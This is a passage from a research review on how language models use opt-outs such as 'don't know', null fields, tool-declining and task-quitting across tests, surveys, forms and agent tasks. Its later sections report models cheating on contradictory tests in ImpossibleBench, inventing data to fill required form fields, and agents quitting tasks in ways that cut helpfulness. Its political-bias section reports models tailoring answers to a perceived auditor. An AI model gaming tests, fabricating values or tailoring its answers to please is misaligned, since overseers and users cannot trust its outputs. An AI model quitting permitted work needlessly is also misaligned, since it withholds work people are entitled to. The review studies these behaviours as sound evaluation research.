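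Moon corrected for overconfidence before applying the threshold. In a fresh conversation, the model saw its own answer and judged whether it was true or false. Moon used the probability the model assigned to "true" as the confidence measure and adjusted it using questions with known answers. If answers with a raw confidence of 90% were right only 60% of the time, the program would treat 90% as 60%. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 small models.

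| Threshold | Questions answered, "I abstain" line | Questions answered, outside threshold | Accuracy of those answers, "I abstain" line | Accuracy of those answers, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

The share of questions answered fell as the outside threshold rose, which had not happened with the stated threshold. At 50%, the outside threshold scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line, probably because it answered more questions, not because it was better at choosing them. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when the two methods answered equal numbers of questions. At 75%, their scores were too close to separate, and at 90%, neither method differed much from always abstaining.

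These results also overstate how well the method works, because the adjustment used known answers from the same set of questions. When Moon adjusted the confidence measure on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, the program answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than always abstaining. The adjustment had presumably made the models look more reliable on obscure facts than they were. When Moon instead adjusted the measure on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at 50%.

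A designer who wants to use this method therefore needs known answers to questions like the ones users will ask. For OLMo 3, 100 such answers weren't enough to beat always abstaining at a threshold of 75%, but 200 were. The method also needs an extra request to the model for every answer. Moon cites work in which models trained for one particular error penalty beat an outside threshold when that penalty was very high, so training may be a better choice when the penalty is fixed.

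### Why larger models may respond more

Moon gave the four released small models questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, similar to those Kalai and colleagues used. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, both these models and the frontier models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. None of the small models abstained detectably more often at 90% than at 75%, whereas the frontier models did.

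Differences in knowledge may explain some of this contrast. If a small model has less than a 50% chance of being right on almost every question, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% gives it little reason to change its decisions. A frontier model probably has many more answers with a 50% to 90% chance of being right. But differences in knowledge can't explain why the small models also ignored the threshold when the prompt gave them the probability.

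The frontier models could also reason before replying, which gave them a chance to compare their confidence with the threshold. Wu and colleagues found that models rarely calculated an expected score unless they were prompted separately for the decision. But reasoning models also did badly in their experiment, and Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models hardly reacted to enormous penalties. The prompts in those two experiments gave only points, whereas Kalai and colleagues gave the threshold itself, which may have made the rule easier to follow.

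Larger models seem to do better on at least part of the task. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model made better use of a probability stated in the prompt. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rates of two 32-billion-parameter models by only about one percentage point. Giving frontier models both the question and the probability would show whether they can reliably compare the probability with the threshold, or whether they also abstain more mainly because a strict-sounding rule makes them cautious.

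## Opinions, preferences and ratings, where no answer is correct

A confidence threshold makes sense only if an answer can be right or wrong. A tester can't mark a model's reply to "The rich are too highly taxed" as correct or incorrect, and so can't count false answers or work out whether abstaining would have scored better. If the model has to choose and replies "Disagree", the reply may reflect a leaning it would also show elsewhere, it may be nearly random, or it may come from the format, such as a tendency to choose the first answer listed.

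Testers can separate these explanations by asking again in different ways. A model that answers "Disagree" in ten runs out of ten is unlikely to be choosing at random. If it switches to "Agree" when the tester reverses the options, it was choosing by position in the list. If it still answers "Disagree" after the reversal and several rewordings, its leaning is at least stable within this kind of questionnaire. A free-text question can then show whether it takes the same side, or any side, when it doesn't have to choose.

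Repeat runs reveal little if the tester sets the model's temperature to zero, a common setting that makes the model always produce its most likely next word. A model that gives "Disagree" a probability of 51% and "Agree" 49% will then answer "Disagree" in every run.

### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

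Röttger and colleagues first gave the quiz to ten models without that pressure. Three of the four GPT models never chose a listed answer, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose one for only 76% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that didn't fit the format. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, but only six of the 100 replies refused to answer. A single "no opinion" option would have hidden the fact that 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side.

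The forcefulness of the prompt also mattered. GPT-3.5 usually complied with an instruction to pick an answer, but GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction, but not when the prompt added "or I will lose my job".

The researchers tried ten nearly identical wordings on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that complied most. One wording, for example, asked for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Changing the wording moved each model's overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz in 2020. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every wording, so their general leaning was much more stable than their individual answers.

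The models also gave different answers when they had to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the quiz, and Mistral did so with 23. No statement moved the other way. Röttger and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards right-wing economics and libertarian social views. But a general tendency to disagree in free text could produce the same shift, since disagreeing with a left-wing statement counts as a move to the right. Of 200 of these texts that the researchers checked by hand, 79% expressed disagreement with the statement and 16% expressed agreement. The free-text format therefore seems to affect the answers too.

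Researchers still use the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent way to compare many models, but cautions that the results describe the models' positions on this test, not their unconstrained political reasoning.

A habit of agreeing with statements doesn't explain the left-wing scores. All six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) scored strongly left, but a model that agreed with everything would have scored as right-wing, because the paper classifies 36 of the quiz's statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing.

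The study proposes that models adapt their answers to the person they think is asking. When asked to describe that person, models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar in 94% of descriptions and cited the multiple-choice format as the clue in 91%. A quiz might therefore measure what a model expects a researcher to want. However, the models placed this person at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. Matching that person's politics would not produce a strongly left-wing score, so the explanation works only if the models expect left-wing answers to please a fairly neutral researcher.

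*The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the left-wing lean may be an artifact of forced choice. The instruction-tuned model it examines gave balanced replies to all 84 political prompts when it could write freely, and a classifier that read the model's internal states placed it slightly on the Republican side. This is good evidence that the model doesn't volunteer left-wing views in such conversations, but its forced answers could still contain some information. People who said they had "no opinion" on nuclear power gave related answers when later questions left out that option, and a model may likewise have a weak tendency that appears only when it has to choose.

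Whether such a tendency matters depends on what else it predicts. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models 75 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting questionnaire, and tested how they would vote in actual referendums. Models' questionnaire answers tend to resemble those of left-wing parties, but their referendum votes were closest to those of Die Mitte and the FDP, which Barmettler describes as centrist.

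Two models voted "No" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A test with mostly progressive proposals would have made them look conservative. Translating the questions also changed some models' answers. Mistral's answers were 50% consistent across languages and GPT-5.4's were 98% consistent, so translation has little effect on some recent models.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) objects that a questionnaire records a preference even for a model that would refuse to give a real user its opinion. The study instead looks for opinions in longer conversations, where the model can refuse and the user can press it. This is closer to how people use chatbots, though several rounds of pressure may also influence the model's reply.

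An opt-out can reveal a model's tendency to avoid choosing, but it may not change the balance of its remaining answers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Skip" to the answers "Yes" and "No" in tests of social bias. Models used it, but their preferences rarely shifted by more than five percentage points from forced choice. Elkjær and Wlezien found much the same in people. The share of questions that models skipped was also a poor guide to how biased they were, as it had been with *BBQ*.

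### Models as survey respondents

Some researchers use a language model in place of human survey respondents, often by telling it to answer as a person of a certain age, income or political party. A model used this way should react to changes in a question as people do, even when people react irrationally. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen et al., 2023) tested nine models on questions from an American opinion survey, without assigning them a persona.

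One experiment added "Don't know" to 126 questions that had a middle answer, such as "Neither favor nor oppose". Earlier survey research suggested that people without an opinion would split between "Don't know" and the middle answer, so fewer should choose the middle. The table shows the change in the share of middle answers, in percentage points, when "Don't know" was added, for Llama 2 both before and after its training as a chat assistant.

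| Model size | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | −4.3 | +1.3 |
| 13B | −4.1 | +0.2 |
| 70B | −2.4 | −1.6 |

The base models all moved in the expected direction, but the changes for the two smaller chat models could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved in the opposite direction and chose the middle answer about 12 points more often. Scrambling the letters inside words, which people can usually still read, shifted its answers to the same questions by about 15 points. So when a model's answers change after "Don't know" is added, the change may have little to do with what the new option means.

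The experiment relies on a clearer comparison with people than the survey evidence supports. In Sturgis and colleagues' survey question on the European Commission, printing "don't know" as an option didn't draw people away from the middle answer. A model whose middle answers don't move could be behaving like these respondents.

Tjuatja and colleagues also repeated each question until the model replied with a valid letter, so models couldn't abstain by replying with something else. They dropped GPT-4 because it so rarely gave a valid letter. Their measure tracks only the middle answer, so it can't show how often a model chose "Don't know".

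Later models can still be very sensitive to format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions for which they had answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of reversing a scale for a cultural difference.

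A simulation can also match a population's average answers but get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of people support both a tax rise and a new railway, and the other half oppose both. A simulation that draws each answer independently will get both averages right, but half of its respondents will support one and oppose the other, which no real person does. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem by finding the simulated respondent closest to each real one across a whole survey. In two American surveys, all six models left some kinds of real people without a close match. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a simple program that drew each answer independently from the human averages.

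None of this research seems to directly compare how often simulated and real respondents say "don't know", although the comparison would be easy to make. It could matter a great deal on obscure subjects. About half the people in Sturgis and colleagues' survey had no opinion on the European Commission's performance, so a simulation in which everyone had a view would attribute opinions to people who had none. Even a simulation with the right overall share of "don't know" answers could be misleading if they came from the wrong people, since poorly informed people tend to give that answer more than well-informed ones.

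A model might also fail to imitate someone who has no preference, even when the prompt describes that person as indifferent. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), one description is of a user who is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model has to report what the description says, make a forced choice between the finishes for the user, and choose from a list that includes an indifferent option. If it reports the indifference correctly but always chooses muted finishes, it has understood the description without acting on it. If it then selects the indifferent option when that is offered, the forced-choice format was the main problem.

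The reporting task also distinguishes "the user is indifferent" from "the description does not state the user's preference". This distinction matters to a shop that uses a simulated customer, because the shop can sell an indifferent customer either finish but should ask a customer whose preference it doesn't know.

### What an indifferent answer does to preference tests

Researchers also use forced choice to study what models themselves seem to value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to reply "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number representing how strongly the model prefers it.

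Their formula treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

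Larger models' choices fitted this formula better and were rarely circular (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x). GPT-4o's rankings remained similar when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or changed the labels. These checks suggest that the choices reflect stable leanings, although every version of the questions required the model to choose.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models can express indifference even when they have to choose. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and this made the estimated utilities better at predicting other choices.

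The car example is persuasive evidence that "always A" can occur when two outcomes are close in value, but it doesn't show that the model considers them exactly equal. If $3,000 were worth exactly as much as the car, $3,100 should be worth more. A model that still replied "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500 might have no settled way to compare cars with money, or might be defaulting to "A" whenever the choice is difficult. A 50–50 split is consistent with any of these cases.

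Khan and colleagues let models say that they were indifferent, and report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate with this option. In that paper, Mazeika and colleagues had estimated, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such an estimate combines many forced choices, so a slight tendency in each could produce a striking ratio even if the model would usually decline to rank the lives.

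In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then through choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. One version forced the models to pick a side, and the other also let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The researchers ranked the values using only the replies that picked a side, then measured how well the abstract ranking matched the ranking from the dilemmas.

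When the abstract questions included these options, the models used them in 48% to 100% of cases. The remaining answers better predicted the models' forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. We would expect this if the options removed weak or arbitrary answers. The evidence is also much clearer than in surveys of people, where an opt-out rarely strengthened the relationships between answers.

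Offering the options in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation instead, to around zero or below for many models. These models may still have consistent values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that abstains on 90% of the abstract comparisons leaves only 12 to rank them with, fewer than the 15 needed to link all 16 values. The resulting ranking is mostly noise, whatever the model's preferences are.

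Mahajan and colleagues count both "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as neutral, but the first means that the two values matter equally, while the second means that the question leaves out something relevant. "Depends" is a sensible reply when the question is whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, because the answer could differ between a courtroom and a doctor's waiting room. It is harder to justify when a dilemma already describes the situation in detail.

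A "neither" option would also show whether a model would choose to do either task at all, which forced choice leaves open. A model might choose writing an insult over writing a threat 95% of the time and still prefer to write neither. Adding the same number to every utility in Mazeika and colleagues' formula changes none of the probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. If "do neither task" is one of the outcomes, its utility can serve as a baseline, with the tasks the model would choose to do above it and those it would choose to avoid below it.

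Even consistent choices may not affect a model's other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities that predicted more than 85% of held-out choices in all 28 tests. It then told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition, and compared the work they produced for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behavior. This suggests that a utility fitted to forced choices may describe little more than how a model answers such questions.

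### Ties and "both acceptable" in model judging

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' replies, for instance to decide which of two is better. A tie can mean that the replies are equally good, that both are unacceptable, or that the judge can't tell.

Suppose a judge prefers model A's reply on 30 prompts and model B's on 20, and has no preference on the other 50. Model A's win rate is 60% if the tester leaves out the ties, and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. If the judge has to pick a winner and chooses the first reply whenever it has no preference, model A wins 80% of the time when its replies always come first, but only 30% when they always come second. Judging every pair in both orders gives an average of 55%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used both orders and left ties out of its win rates, which makes any difference look larger than counting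 them as half-wins would.

Repeating the judgment can also show whether a verdict is firm. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that model judges' ratings are inconsistent across repeated runs. A judge that picks A in five runs and B in five is better described as undecided, even if it was never offered a tie.

Forced choice causes a less obvious problem when developers check a judge against human ratings. They usually ask several people to rate each item, combine the ratings into one "correct" label, and count how often the judge agrees. But some items have more than one reasonable rating. Consider two comments that 100 people must rate as toxic or not toxic:

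- For the first comment, 60 people think only "toxic" is reasonable and 40 think only "not toxic" is.
- For the second, 40 people think only "not toxic" is reasonable. The other 60 think both ratings are, and choose "toxic" when they have to pick.

Two comments can each receive 60 votes for "toxic" and 40 for "not toxic", even though only 40 people would accept "not toxic" for the first and all 100 would accept it for the second. A judge that rates the second comment "not toxic" will count as wrong, although nobody would object to its answer.

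Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine models as judges in 11 rating tasks. The usual method of checking judges could lead developers to select one that performed up to 31% worse than the one they would have chosen by allowing for several reasonable ratings.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced ratings alone aren't enough to determine which ratings people find reasonable, even if the raters never make mistakes. Letting raters select every rating they find reasonable solves this, as does adding a "Maybe" option and telling them to use it when both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete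 set.

The earlier version also shows how much a poorly defined opt-out can affect results. It used a collection of online comments that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into a single category, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of the people in that category would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often two judges would have agreed with the human raters on whether to block a comment.

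| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude looks far better if "hard to say" means "not toxic", but Mistral looks better if 30% or more of these raters would have accepted "toxic". Mistral's perfect score is less impressive than it seems because, if its verdicts were the same in every row, it must have called at least 94% of the comments toxic, the share on which the human decision changed. To find out which row is closest to the truth, someone would have to ask a sample of the same raters whether they would also have accepted "toxic". Collecting more ratings in the same format wouldn't answer this.

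## Opt-outs in forms, tool calls and agent tasks

Outside tests, a model's choice from a fixed list often goes straight to another program. A shop might have a model read each customer's email, fill in a delivery date and a complaint category, and send the result to a database. If the email mentions no date and the form doesn't allow a blank, the model has to invent one, and the shop may not notice until the parcel arrives on the wrong day.

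### How a form forces an answer

Developers usually write these forms in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. A schema lists the fields and the values that each one allows. The developer can describe the schema in the prompt and hope that the model follows it, or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. (Lee did this with tool names.) *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rule for each step:

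q(v) = p(v) ÷ Z if the schema permits token v, and 0 if it doesn't

Here p(v) is the model's own probability for the token, and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose a form asks for a customer's mood, and the model gives a 90% probability to starting a sentence such as "There is no information about this", 6% to "mixed", 3% to "positive" and 1% to "negative". If the schema permits only the three mood words, their probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%. The database then receives "mixed", without any record that the model gave 90% to a different response.

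Constrained decoding fixes errors of form. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models followed the schema in about 79% to 93% of their replies without it and in 100% with it. It corrected missing fields and numbers written as text, but not errors in following the meaning of an instruction.

OpenAI warns users of its Structured Outputs feature that the model will always try to fit the schema, "which can result in hallucinations if the input is completely unrelated". It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, marking a field as required forces the model to provide a value, and if the prompt has too little context, the model relies mainly on its training data. Google treats fields as optional unless the developer marks them as required, while OpenAI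 requires every field.

### Blanks, "other" and refusals

The shop's form might start like this, with "enum" marking a closed list of permitted values:

```
"delivery_date": {"type": "string"},
"category": {"type": "string",
             "enum": ["billing", "delivery", "damage"]}
```

A version with opt-outs keeps both fields but permits more replies:

```
"delivery_date": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
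"category": {"type": "string",
             "enum": ["billing", "delivery", "damage",
                      "other", "cannot_tell"]}
```

The date is now nullable, so the model can enter "null", JSON's word for no value. Of the two new categories, "other" is a none-of-the-above option, for emails such as a complaint about a rude employee, and "cannot_tell" is a cannot-be-determined option, for emails that say only "I'm very unhappy". If the list offered only "other", both kinds of email would go there, and a manager who saw many of them might add new categories when the real problem was vague emails.

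A nullable field also differs from an optional one, which the model can leave out. dottxt, which makes software for structured output, explains that a missing field means "we didn't ask" or "not applicable", while null means "we asked, but the answer is unknown". Even null can be ambiguous, since it might mean that the email gives no date or that the model couldn't read a blurred attachment. A separate field for the reason would distinguish these cases. dottxt also advises against making every field optional, because programs that use the output couldn't rely on any field being there.

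OpenAI recommends allowing null as a substitute for optional fields. In its example of a weather tool, the temperature unit's type allows null, but the list of permitted values contains only "F" and "C". Under JSON Schema's rules, a value must match both the type and the list, so other software might reject a null that OpenAI's system accepts. Adding null to the list is safer.

OpenAI's replies can also contain a separate refusal field, which shows that the model declined for safety reasons. This stops a refusal from breaking the program that reads the form. The field isn't meant for missing information, so the form still has to allow a null for cases where the model can't find the delivery date.

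Some forms hide missing information by design. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting information from images, tells models what to enter when they can't find the value for a required field. In a text field they should enter a hash sign, and in a closed list they should choose the first permitted value unless the schema sets a default. A program can easily detect the hash sign, but in the shop's original form, the closed-list rule would turn every email with no clear category into a billing complaint.

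*ExtractBench* (2026) scores omissions, where a model leaves out a value that the document contains, separately from hallucinations, where it supplies a value that the document doesn't contain. These correspond to false abstentions and false answers. A single accuracy figure would count an empty date field and an invented date as equally bad, though the invented date is usually harder to notice.

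### Whether models use the blank

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how much the answer format affects models' responses. He showed 13 models social media posts with the number of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in free text, in a form that permitted null or "insufficient_evidence", or in a form that required a mood, a list of themes and a representative quote. The table shows how often seven of the models invented a reaction.

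| Model | Free text | Form with opt-outs | Form without opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The results for GPT-5.5 are the clearest evidence that a form can cause false answers. In free text, it almost always answered that there was no information, and it chose an opt-out every time the form included one. When the form had no opt-out, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials.

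The other results give weaker support to Usman's conclusion that forms generally cause hallucination. Nine of the 13 models invented reactions in at least 82% of their free-text replies, so the form could not raise that rate much. He also writes that all nine models with downloadable weights ignored the opt-outs, but Gemma 4 26B invented a reaction in only 60% of trials when the form included opt-outs, less often than in free text.

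Haiku's figure in the last column is 0% because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and explained why in ordinary prose. Opus did the same in 39 of 53. These refusals are honest, but a program that expects JSON will treat them as crashes. GPT-5.5 with the opt-outs was the only combination that never invented a reaction or broke the format.

Usman repeated the test on four commercial models, using customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. On a form without opt-outs, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials but never invented a quote. It wrote "no quote available" in the quote field, which accepted any text. A free-text field therefore lets a model opt out even if the designer didn't plan for it, much as "neither support nor oppose" did for respondents in the British survey on invented bills. With a closed list, the designer has to add an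 opt-out.

The three Claude models invented nothing about these customers. When the tickets included the transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't just avoiding the form. But Sonnet had invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of the earlier trials, so a developer can't assume that a model that leaves one form blank will do the same with another.

An instruction isn't a reliable substitute for an opt-out. Usman told six models not to infer the mood and to state when no data existed. When the form required an answer, the instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5. It worked in every trial for Phi-4, which entered null even though the form didn't permit it. He ran only ten trials per model, but the contrast is large.

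Making the opt-out available through constrained decoding didn't help five small models either. In about 200 trials, they never used it for the mood, the themes or the quote. They used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy, typically after inventing everything else. Usman takes this to mean that the models noticed the option but avoided it where it would mean giving up an answer. The 12 uses show that the models that used it could produce the word, but not why they did so only for that field. Most of the five never used it at all.

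A field's name may also matter, because a model writes the name before the value, and the name affects the value. A field called "delivery_date_if_stated" might lead to fewer invented dates than "delivery_date", but a developer would have to test this.

### Calling a tool, asking or declining

A tool call is also a form. To use a weather service, a model writes the tool's name and fills in its required inputs, such as a city. This can go wrong if no tool fits the request or if the user hasn't given a required input. The model should say that it can't help in the first case and ask for the missing input in the second.

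*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested whether models could choose the right reply to each of 3,652 questions. The four options were to answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't answer the question. In one example, the model has a tool that retrieves student records, but the user asks for the students' grades. A direct answer was always wrong because the researchers had removed questions that a model could answer from memory.

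A language model created the questions by altering existing ones, for instance by deleting a required input. In a manually checked sample, 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers were of good quality, so even a perfect model might not score 100%.

The table compares *When2Call* with an older test of irrelevant tools from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The third column shows how often a model chose to call a tool when it had none.

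| Model | Correct on *When2Call* | Called a nonexistent tool | Correct on BFCL irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 26% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64% | 22% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49% | 23% | 61% |
| xLAM 8x22B | 48% | 9% | 75% |

A model that always called a tool would get 35% on *When2Call*, because calling a tool was the right reply to 1,295 of the questions. The open models did only moderately better. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the GPT-4 scores, because *When2Call* compared the probabilities that the open models gave to four prepared replies, while the GPT-4 models wrote their own replies and another model classified them.

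BFCL's irrelevance test checks only whether the model avoids calling a tool, so a model can pass by making up tomorrow's weather. Its tools are also often unrelated to the question, which makes them easier to reject. A billing tool is easier to rule out for a weather question than a student records tool is for a request for grades. This helps explain how xLAM could reject 75% of irrelevant tools and still do poorly on *When2Call*. Qwen and xLAM rarely chose "unable to answer" and often asked for more information or answered directly instead, so they avoided the tool call without identifying the problem.

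Training can make a model too cautious. When Ross and colleagues added their examples to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, its score on *When2Call* rose from 48% to 68%, but its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 58% to 52%. Training it on pairs of right and wrong replies worked better, with scores of 69% on *When2Call* and 54% on ordinary calls. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs rose from 49% to 70% on *When2Call* and kept its accuracy on ordinary calls. As Rath found with "unknown" answers, what the model learns depends on both how the examples are presented and how often abstaining is right.

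Sometimes a model should answer directly because calling a tool would waste time. It doesn't need a calculator to add 2 and 3, for example. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) therefore runs every task without tools first. It labels a task easy if models can mostly solve it alone and hard if they almost never can, so it can detect both unnecessary calls and missing ones.

The scores in the table are for models from 2024. BFCL has since added longer tasks. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say that the best models now do single calls very well, but that memory and long tasks remain hard. On October 26, 2026, LLM Reference's *BFCL* page listed overall scores from 7.2 to 77.5 for 56 model versions.

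These totals are a weak measure of abstention, because questions where no tool fits count for only 10% of the overall score. As in Lee's test, readers also need to see how often a model calls a tool when one does fit. EvalScope, a testing program that includes BFCL, lists 1,124 questions with irrelevant tools and only 16 in the category where a tool is relevant. One mistake in those 16 changes the category's score by more than six points, so the ordinary calling tasks are a better check for excessive caution.

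### Letting an agent stop

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools and seeing the result of each step. If it can't complete the task properly, it may keep trying until it finds an improper way to finish. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied this by giving models programming tasks whose written instructions contradicted the automatic tests. A model could pass the tests only by breaking the instructions, so it counted every pass as cheating.

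In the harder set, based on real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks with directly contradictory tests and o3 on 49%. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end a task immediately by submitting a message asking for human intervention. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but the drop was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. They report that performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

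The earlier instructions had already told the models to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, but the new option gave them a definite way to do it. Eltahir and colleagues found a similar difference between permission to answer "none" and a printed "none of these" option, which helped some models much more than others.

Part of the improvement could have come from ending the task early, because agents that continue after a failed attempt have more chances to cheat. But allowing several attempts raised average cheating across the models from 33% to 38%, so ending early probably explains only a small part of GPT-5's 45-point drop.

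Clear instructions were enough on simpler tasks. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt told it to pass all the tests, but only 1% when the prompt told it to stop if the tests were flawed. In the larger software projects, replacing a looser prompt with a strict one reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. A formal way to stop therefore seems most useful in long tasks, where an initial instruction has less influence.

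Agents can also do harm when a task is possible but the request is unclear. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, give the example of a user who wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note. The note contains two addresses and nobody can reverse the payment, so an agent that picks the first address might lose all the user's money.

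The researchers tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks of this kind, involving banking, medical records, door locks and other tools. One prompt had no option to quit. A second allowed the agent to quit at any time. A third also required it to quit in certain cases, for example if it needed more information to act safely, unless it could safely look for that information first. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

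On average, the simple option raised safety by 0.17 points and lowered helpfulness by less than 0.01. The detailed option raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. These are the changes that the detailed option made for some of the models.

| Model | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.97 | −0.31 | 58% |
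| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.67 | −0.15 | 48% |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.29 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.08 | +0.09 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0% |

The average loss of 0.03 points understates how much helpfulness models lose by quitting, because it includes models that hardly ever quit. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more helpful without quitting a single task, so quitting can't have been the reason. The six commercial models lost an average of 0.10 points, and GPT-4o lost 0.31 from a starting score of 1.16, about a quarter of its helpfulness.

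The safety gains are also hard to interpret, because an agent that quits before doing anything risky gets the full 3 points. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit a random 72% of the tasks before taking any action and averaged its original 1.01 on the rest, it would have scored about 2.45, more than the 2.22 it actually got. It may still have chosen sensibly when to quit, since some quits could have come after a risky step and lowered its score, but the experiment can't show that it chose better than chance.

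All 144 tasks contained a hidden risk, so the experiment also couldn't measure how often agents would quit safe tasks. A fair test would mix safe and risky tasks and report needless quits separately. In the Bitcoin example, asking the user which address to use and then continuing seems better than quitting. Bonagiri and colleagues likewise describe quitting as a coarse tool and propose that agents learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and stopping.

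### Leaving a conversation

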